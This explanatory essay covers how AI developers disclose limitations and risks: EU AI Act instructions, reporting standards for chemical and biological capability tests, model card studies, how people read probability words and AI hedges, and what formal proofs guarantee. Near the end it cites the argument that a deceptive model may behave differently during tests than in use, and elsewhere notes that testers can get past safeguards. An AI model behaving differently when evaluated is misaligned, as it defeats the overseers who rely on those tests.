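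Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to come with instructions for the organisations that operate them. The instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information", as quoted in activemind.legal's *Article 13*. They must cover the system's characteristics, limitations, performance and any residual risks, according to INNOQ's plain-language summary, *Article 13*. The requirement will apply from the same postponed dates as Article 9, December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

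Instructions are harder to keep "concise" when they must also be "complete", so a provider will have to decide which limitations matter most to its customers. The provider may also not know all the limitations. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model can test the tool, but it will struggle to write complete instructions if the model's developer has not disclosed where the model fails.

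### Reporting tests for dangerous capabilities

Limitations in the evidence matter most when a developer says that a test found nothing dangerous. A low score may reflect poor prompts or active safeguards rather than a lack of ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that would help readers tell the difference. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

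- **Relevance:** which threat the test addresses, and what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how the testers tried to draw out its best performance.
- **Results:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
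- **Baseline:** how well people did on the same test, or another useful comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and who disagreed.

STREAM assesses only how tests are reported. A developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a bad test, though readers could then see that it was bad.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question,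 full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which its conclusion would be false.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers had not yet published that method when OpenAI released its report, but OpenAI could still have warned that the easier format might hide a difference.

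Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format. Even so, a reader who knows the model performs about as well as an expert would judge the risk very differently from one who knows only that it beats earlier Gemini models.

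The reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so they probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. They also predate STREAM, and all three models are now old, so the reports show what was missing in 2025 rather than what developers publish today.

### How much developers disclose

The largest studies of disclosure cover Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 32,111 model cards on the site in October 2022, using keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% of cards described how the developer had trained the model, but only 17% had a section on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had one. Nearly nine in ten of those sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production.

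Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, repeated the exercise on 461,181 cards from July 2024, with a broader search that also included words such as "bias" and "misuse". They found a relevant section in 14% of cards, down from 17% when they applied the same search to the 2022 collection. Even that overstates the amount of disclosure:

| Cards in July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
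|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 14% |
| With some substance in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| With substance not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Most of the empty sections still contained the website's unfilled template. The copying is more excusable because many developers start from someone else's model and train it further, and the original model's limitations often still apply. But a copied list cannot include any problems the extra training introduced.

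Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers list in model cards with a database of real incidents. Malicious use made up over 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the listed risks. The database relies on news reports, which may favour dramatic cases, but a gap this wide suggests that developers think more about how their models fail than about how people might abuse them.

Most models on Hugging Face come from small teams and hobbyists, so these figures reveal little about large companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the index included Chinese companies for the first time. In 2024 every company had submitted its own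 report, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues had to compile the reports for six of the 13. The individual results are more informative than the trend:

| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
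| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference between the first two rows: good capability results help sell a model, while risk results might help someone sue. The last row is a reason to trust the capability results in the first row less, because a model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers. The 2025 index now scores limitations and risks together, so it cannot show whether companies have become better or worse at disclosing limitations.

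Newer publications describe similar gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest for outsiders to reproduce.

### Whether disclosure reduces risk

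The ISO/IEC guide on safety standards ranks information for users last among three ways to reduce risk. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safer, then add guards, and only then provide instructions and warnings. They may not use information as a substitute for the other two. The guide uses this order because a safer design tends to stay safe, whereas guards can fail and people might not follow instructions.

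When software can recognise the condition in which it fails, the developer should usually build in a guard and not just publish a notice. The imaginary prescription reader misreads 3% of handwritten doses, so 1,000 handwritten prescriptions would produce 30 errors. If staff follow the notice's advice and type in half of those doses themselves, 15 errors remain. If the software instead detects 98% of handwritten prescriptions and refuses to read them, only 20 get through, and the expected number of errors is less than one.

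Developers of general-purpose models have a partial excuse for warning users about a failure instead of fixing it. They often do not know how to remove the failure from a neural network or how to predict which answers will be wrong. A warning may then be the best measure available, but the remaining risk may still be too high.

The guide requires attention to reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means any unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. This applies even to uses that a company has called "out of scope". For example, a company that knows many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms should test its medical answers even if it tells users not to ask.

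Disclosure is most useful when the reader can act on it. A hospital that learns about the handwriting problem can buy different software, but its patients will probably never see the instructions. A job applicant can do little about a flaw in the tool that screens applications, even after reading about it.

There is little direct evidence that model cards make anyone safer. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. That gives developers a selfish reason to write cards, which took about 40 minutes each, but does not show that people used the models more carefully. If a card mainly attracts more users, it could increase the total harm.

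Disclosure could also push developers to fix their systems. Users of the toxicity program noticed its bias against terms for gay people, and its developers reduced the bias in later versions. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 12 company policies it examined used phrases such as "may consider" for significant steps like pausing development. A company with such a policy can disclose a serious limitation and continue as before without violating the policy.

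### What developers can reasonably withhold

Publishing some details, such as the exact prompt that defeats a developer's safeguards, would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues add that a report can do harm merely by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility. Developers also keep test questions private so that later models do not train on them, and training methods private so that competitors do not copy them.

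These are good reasons to withhold some things, but users and attackers mostly need different information. Telling customers that skilled testers took about 40 hours to get past a safeguard would help them judge how far to rely on it without revealing the testers' method. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about Anthropic's private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. One sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have shown readers whether the test required recalling facts or planning an attack, and the other 32 could have stayed secret.

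When even that is too risky, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it. The third party has to say whether the details support the developer's conclusion, because confirming that it has seen them establishes only that they exist. Readers can then rely on its judgment if they trust it.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for hiding limitations than for hiding training methods. A competitor who hears that this prescription reader struggles with handwriting learns almost nothing about how to build one, but does gain a sales argument, which may be the real worry. Security can also be a convenient excuse. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models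 from theft to score on that indicator.

Hiding a product's faults can be deadly. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to a serious risk of heart disease. Doctors who knew of the risk could have prescribed something else. If an AI developer cannot safely tell users when its system fails, it should block that use, or withhold the system until it can, so that users don't have to discover the failure themselves.

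## How readers understand statements of risk

A developer can disclose everything it knows about a risk and still mislead readers who interpret its words differently than it intended. Most research on such misunderstandings comes from climate science and medicine, where experts have long used fixed vocabularies for probability.

### Words for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a scale on which "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" a chance below 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of this scale that drew almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one expressed. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.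 Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university.

Some participants could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With only the table, 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" were in the intended range, compared with 32% when the range was in the sentence. For "very likely", the share rose from 19% to 37%, so almost two thirds of estimates were still wrong even when participants could see the correct range. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that one of the researchers thought people let their opinions influence their answers.

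Budescu also recommends redefining the words to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from American responses and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of estimates fell within the right range, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. This works well for the middle of the scale but does little for severe AI risks. A one in 100 and a one in a million chance of catastrophe are both "very unlikely", but the difference between them could decide whether a developer should release a model.

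Drug leaflets describe smaller risks with five terms that the European Commission defined for the frequency of side effects. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such terms.

| Term | Official meaning | Average public estimate | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
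| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% to 100% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 0% to 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 0% to 80% |

People's average estimate of the risk described as "rare" was at least 100 times too high. They also barely distinguished "common" from "very common", although the official scale puts them in different bands.

Numbers also convey risk better than words. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials of drug information. People who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its likelihood about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the figure, and for "rare" the gap was about ten points. Those who read numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the drug, but they often overestimated the risk too. *Regulatory Interventions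 for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes 120 patients taking statins, whose average estimate was 18% for "rare" and 2.1% for the equivalent number. Even the lower estimate was about 20 times the top of the official range for "rare".

People do somewhat better when they can see the whole scale. Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, gave patients a frequency and asked them to choose one of the five terms. For a side effect that affects one person in 4,000, only 24% chose "rare", the official answer, but the most popular choice was "uncommon", one step away. Readers who see only one term don't have this scale, which may be why their guesses are so far off.

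Most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined. Doctors sometimes avoid numbers, though, because they expect patients to dislike them.

### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic has rated some catastrophic risks "very low", and a cautious developer might write "very low but not negligible". None of these experiments tested that phrase, but they suggest that readers would interpret it very differently. A member of the public who treats "very low" like "rare" might imagine a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an aviation engineer one in a billion. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the chance is per year, per model or for all time.

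Calling a risk "not negligible" doesn't narrow its probability much, because what counts as negligible depends on the harm. A one in a million chance is negligible if the harm is missing a bus, but not if it is killing everyone. A developer who uses the phrase is therefore expressing a view that the risk deserves attention.

The drug studies suggest that vague wording would lead the public to overestimate the risk, so it may not even help the developer's reputation. That prediction is uncertain because people have experienced drug side effects but not AI catastrophes.

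Wording can also change what readers believe about the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought that scientists agreed less about a climate outcome, and that there was less evidence behind it, when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability", although the two terms express about the same chance. If readers of AI risk reports react similarly, they will confuse the probability of harm with the developer's confidence in its argument.

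### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A developer might leave out its uncertainty because it fears that readers will trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a vague warning that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Both groups then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

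| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. When all four experiments were pooled, people who saw a range trusted the number slightly less, but did not trust its source detectably less. The vague warning reduced both kinds of trust, and it reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as the range did. The result did not depend on people's prior opinions, even when the number was about immigration.

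Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than did readers who saw only "3.9%", but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning reduced trust in the people behind the number, by 0.12. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range had no detectable effect on trust, whether the figure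 was for current deaths or a forecast. The forecast result is more relevant to AI risk, because most important claims about AI risk concern the future.

Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study. Averages may hide opposite reactions, since a source that admits uncertainty can seem more honest but less competent. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest because it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers.

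Stating uncertainty may help preserve trust later, when the estimate turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. They then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, and trust fell more among those who had heard the confident announcement, even though the new figure was also outside the range given to the other group. The cautious announcement used softer language throughout, so the range alone may not explain the difference.

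Giving a range may reduce trust only slightly, partly because readers don't take the range in. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range, and people considered the number about equally uncertain each time. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Even when the summary included a margin of error, only 21% to 36% of readers understood what it implied, compared with at most 4% when it didn't.

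Adding a plain sentence about how sure the researchers were also helped, raising correct understanding from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway. This uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence, which a range around the result does not cover. Holst and colleagues cite trials in which people told nothing about the quality of the evidence tended to assume it was high. Those told it was low trusted the information less, as they should have. Someone who sees a risk rating of "very low" with no comment on the evidence will probably assume that the evidence is good, though Anthropic's staff survey was not good evidence.

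### When AI models express uncertainty

People who use a chatbot usually have only its wording to go on when deciding how far to rely on an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Their 301 participants judged answers from three models without seeing that probability. They overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

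Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, fairly sure or very sure. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are out of date, but a long and fluent explanation from a newer model could mislead people in the same way.

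Matching words to confidence is difficult because people react to small differences in phrasing. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
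| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People ignored answers that began "I'm not 100% sure" as often as those that began "I'm not sure", even though someone who is 95% confident could truthfully say they're not 100% sure. The word "maybe" probably contributed. People relied on answers that began "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention confidence, as much as those that began "I'm fairly sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The jump from 4% to over 50% is much too large to be chance.

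In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedging improves decisions. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved by rejecting more of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

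The higher accuracy is the important result, because a fall in trust can be good or bad. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its developer could attach the same disclaimer to every answer, and a user could respond by rejecting half of them at random. Or the assistant could hedge on 40 answers, 25 of which are wrong, and the user could reject those 40.

| Approach | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
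|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Same disclaimer on every answer | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| Hedges on doubtful answers | 55 | 5 | 8% |

Both kinds of warning reduce trust, but only selective hedges improve the user's judgment. The general disclaimer halves errors because the user turns to the system half as often, which the user could have done without a disclaimer.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a similar problem in an experiment with 400 people. Participants solved logic puzzles or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a language model's advice and could answer again. The researchers tested a general disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind reliance. These reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. In some cases, people became more confident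 after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the model.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. They eased worries about privacy more than worries about whether the system worked well. The results don't show that people end up trusting the right systems, which depends on whether certifiers refuse bad ones and whether users understand what the label covers. A patient who relies on a label for medical accuracy has misplaced her trust if the certifier checked only data protection.

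### Showing confidence to executives

In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues propose giving the executives who decide on a release a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence in the claim. A high rating for agreement would require thorough review by outsiders with different incentives. In their cyber misuse example, numerical confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why.

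Separate ratings are better than a single score, which could hide a serious weakness. But an executive may still average them and approve a system because three of the four look good. An excellent argument can't compensate for bad evidence, so the diagram should show that one poor rating may be enough to stop a release.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that an evaluator write a "sentencing statement", a format from Bloomfield and Rushby, explaining why their judgment is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove the claim wrong. The developer would define "unacceptable risk" numerically. Barrett and colleagues would also like to show executives a curve of possible losses and their probabilities, but their own analysis could not produce one.

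One recommendation is to describe a risk as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, because the positive wording may encourage people to take more risk. This may be a useful correction in a company eager to release its model, but it still steers the decision. A developer can easily avoid that by giving both figures.

Barrett and colleagues say that developers should test such diagrams on their intended readers, ideally in randomised trials, and that the designers should stay out of the feedback rounds. Their own diagram is a reasonable proposal, but they report no such trial of it, so evidence that executives would understand it is lacking. Researchers could test it by adapting the tests of understanding that Barrett and colleagues designed in their later work. For example, they could show executives the diagram, lower one rating and ask whether the executives would still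 approve the release.

### One test result written three ways

A hypothetical AI triage assistant reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and decides who needs urgent care. It missed none of 3,000 urgent test cases. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to one in 1,000 urgent cases, at 95% confidence. A hospital group with 50,000 urgent patients a year would then have to allow for up to 50 misses a year on average.

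If the developer wrote that the assistant is "safe", the hospital would have nothing to check or compare and could only decide whether to believe the developer. Some readers will take "safe" to mean that the assistant never misses anyone. Others may become suspicious. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites research showing that people are more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty.

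"Very low risk" is slightly more informative if the same developer rates other products "low" or "medium", because the hospital can rank them. But managers still can't learn from the phrase what the tests found. A manager who takes it to mean 10% will expect 5,000 misses a year and reject the assistant, while one who takes it to mean one in a million will expect a miss every 20 years and may see no need for monitoring.

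A full statement would look like this:

| Element | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | The assistant may put a patient who needs urgent care in the ordinary queue. The delay could cause death or lasting injury. |
| Rate and range | It missed 0 of 3,000 urgent test cases. The true rate could be between zero and 1 in 1,000, which means up to 50 misses a year among 50,000 urgent patients. |
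| Population | Adults who describe their symptoms in English. We have not tested it on children. |
| Conditions | Version 2.1, with patients typing their own answers. |
| Assumptions | The test cases resemble the hospital's patients, and the doctors who marked them as urgent were right. |
| Confidence | The range has 95% confidence, which covers only chance in the selection of test cases. We have not yet compared those cases with the hospital's records. |
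| Risk owner | The hospital group's medical director. |
| Triggers for review | Three confirmed misses in a month, a new version, or a plan to use it for children. |

The head of a children's clinic can now rule the assistant out. A safety engineer can see that an obvious next step is to compare the test cases with hospital records. Anyone who thinks 50 misses a year is too many knows whom to challenge.

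The medical director also needs to know how often the hospital's nurses miss urgent patients without the assistant. If they miss one in 500, or 100 a year, then even 50 misses a year with the assistant would be an improvement. If they miss one in 5,000, or ten a year, the tests can't show that the assistant is as good as the nurses. Showing that would take about 15,000 urgent cases without a miss.

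Three misses a month is a reasonable trigger. If the assistant missed one patient in 1,000, the hospital would expect about four misses a month and would reach the trigger in the first month about four times in five. At a tenth of that rate, it would reach the trigger in only about one year in ten. This assumes that staff look for missed patients, for example by checking whether people in the ordinary queue later needed emergency treatment.

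Many readers will not study eight rows, so the developer should put the main result first: "The assistant missed none of 3,000 urgent test cases but could still miss up to 50 of your 50,000 urgent patients a year." Before publishing this statement, the developer should show it to some hospital staff and ask how many patients the assistant might miss. If most answer "none", the developer needs to rewrite it.

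## What a proof of correctness guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software meets a specification, a precise written statement of what it must do. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof can cover every possible input. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the system, and it depends on assumptions about the computer and its surroundings. It guarantees only that, if these assumptions hold, the specification is met, so a developer with a proof still needs to state the conditions when claiming that a system is correct.

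### A proof about emergency braking

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking as its running example. The goal is to prove that if a car starts in a set of safe states, S, braking keeps it in S, written as EB(S) ⊆ S. A simplified version of the proof needs only school physics.

Suppose a car is moving at *v* metres per second towards a stationary obstacle *d* metres away, and its brakes cut its speed by *a* metres per second every second. It needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so *S* contains every state in which *d* is greater than *v*²/(2*a*).

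1. Call the spare distance m, so m = d − v²/(2a).
2. During braking, d falls at a rate of v. Because v falls at a rate of a, the term v²/(2a) falls at a rate of 2va/(2a), which is also v.
3. Both terms fall at the same rate, so m stays constant.
4. If m is positive when braking starts, it is still positive when the car stops. At that point v is zero and m equals d, so the car has not reached the obstacle.

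If a is 8, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 25 metres to stop. If it brakes 30 metres from the obstacle, it stops with five metres to spare. The same proof covers every other speed and distance in S, but the car can still crash:

| What goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption is false | Rain reduces a from 8 to 5 | The car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h |
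| The model leaves something out | The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond | It hits at 14 km/h |
| The input is wrong | The sensor reads 30 metres when the distance is 22 | It hits at 25 km/h |
| The specification is incomplete | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag | It stops in time, and a lorry hits it from behind |
| The system is not the one in the proof | An update replaces the verified code | Unknown, because the proof covers the old code |

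The proof is valid in all five cases. Engineers could allow for rain and slow brakes by assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds. At 72 km/h the car would then have to brake 46 metres from an obstacle instead of 25, and it would more often brake unnecessarily. The plastic bag is a harder problem because the specification required only that the car stop before the obstacle, so checking the proof more carefully would never reveal the danger from behind. Rueß and Burton call this kind of difference between intended and specified behaviour a semantic gap.

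### The dispute over program proofs

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read, use and rework its proof. They thought nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about programs. In *A polemical overreach* (2019), Lipton recalls another difficulty: a long and complex statement may not capture what people want to prove. "Who proves that the specification is correct?" he asks. Computers can now check the tedious steps, but they can't check whether the specification captures what people want.

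The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a program running on a machine is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that logic alone can't establish what a physical process will do. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to complain that the article misrepresented their field. Fetzer was right about the limits of proof, and few specialists would have claimed otherwise in a technical paper, though advertisements were less careful.

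### VIPER

In the 1980s Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aviation and nuclear power. Nobody can test a chip exhaustively, so, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, VIPER's developers wanted a formal specification and a formal proof that the detailed design implemented it.

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University worked on the proofs. In 1989 Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explained how far they had got:

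| Level of description | What it covers | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction | The standard for the levels below |
| Major state level | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Complete |
| Block model | Units such as memory and arithmetic, and the data passing between them | Cohn had worked out its behaviour but not finished comparing it with the top level |
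| Gate level | The circuit design | No formal proof; one of the designers had checked it by simulation |

Even the complete proof established little. The top two levels used the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to evaluate that formula and would have succeeded even if it had described a chip that could not add. The top-level specification also omitted what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof based on it could show that resetting worked.

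The project exposed minor errors in the top two levels. The manufactured chips did not have them, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents, which makes their absence less reassuring. Cohn herself mistakenly swapped the names of two lines when she translated the designers' diagrams into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty description and found the error only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

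Promotional material offered buyers "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Cohn replied that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, only about a description of one. Another advertisement claimed that there was a proof for the gate-level design, and she thought this could be called false.

In April 1988 a defence minister expected critical military equipment to use the VIPER processor from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Three years later, another minister told MPs that the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system. He acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" over whether VIPER had been proved correct, but said that nobody had found an error in the design and that it was still the best processor available for such work (Hansard, 1991). He declined to say more because Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, had sued the ministry,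 partly over the claim of proof. The company went into liquidation before a trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" meant.

*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) argues that the controversy involved a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Cohn used it to mean a complete chain of valid steps in an explicit logic. Someone who used it more loosely, for any very thorough check, could sincerely call VIPER proved. The minister may have been right about the chip's quality, but a buyer who took "proof" in Cohn's sense would have been misled.

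### What verified software leaves unproved

Later projects proved much more and were more explicit about what they assumed. Klein (2009) and his colleagues verified the C code of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. The project has since removed the compiler from that list for some types of processor by verifying the compiled program directly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which include:

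- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every route by which information can travel.

The project team knows that the last assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, so a program might obtain a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it rules out only leaks through the routes that the model includes.

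The published list is a good reason to trust seL4 more, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The proofs also rule out classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Still, the seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

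| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and operating system | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when only part of one arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupting signal could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification and test cases | 2 | A specification did not stop the system from carrying out a duplicated request twice |

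Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs in three research prototypes. They found 16, but none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked very well where they applied. Most of the 16 bugs came from a few hundred lines of code at the boundary with unverified software. They also built a tool to test that boundary, and it detects 13 of the 16. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the study is a good reason to keep testing software after verifying it.

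Flawed requirements cause more serious failures than coding errors do, including the modern aircraft accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. A proof that the Boeing 737's MCAS software met its requirements would not have prevented the two crashes, because those requirements allowed it to act on data from a single sensor, even if that sensor was faulty.

### The "guaranteed safe" AI proposal

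Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to bring this kind of assurance to powerful AI. They argue that testing is insufficient because attackers may find inputs that testers missed and a deceptive model may behave differently during tests. A guaranteed safe system would come with a quantitative guarantee, which could be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The guarantee depends on three components, and the authors rank possible versions of each by how much safety they would provide:

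| Component | Purpose | A weak version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines acceptable effects | Plain-language rules that another AI interprets | A formal statement of everything people might want, in every context |
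| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

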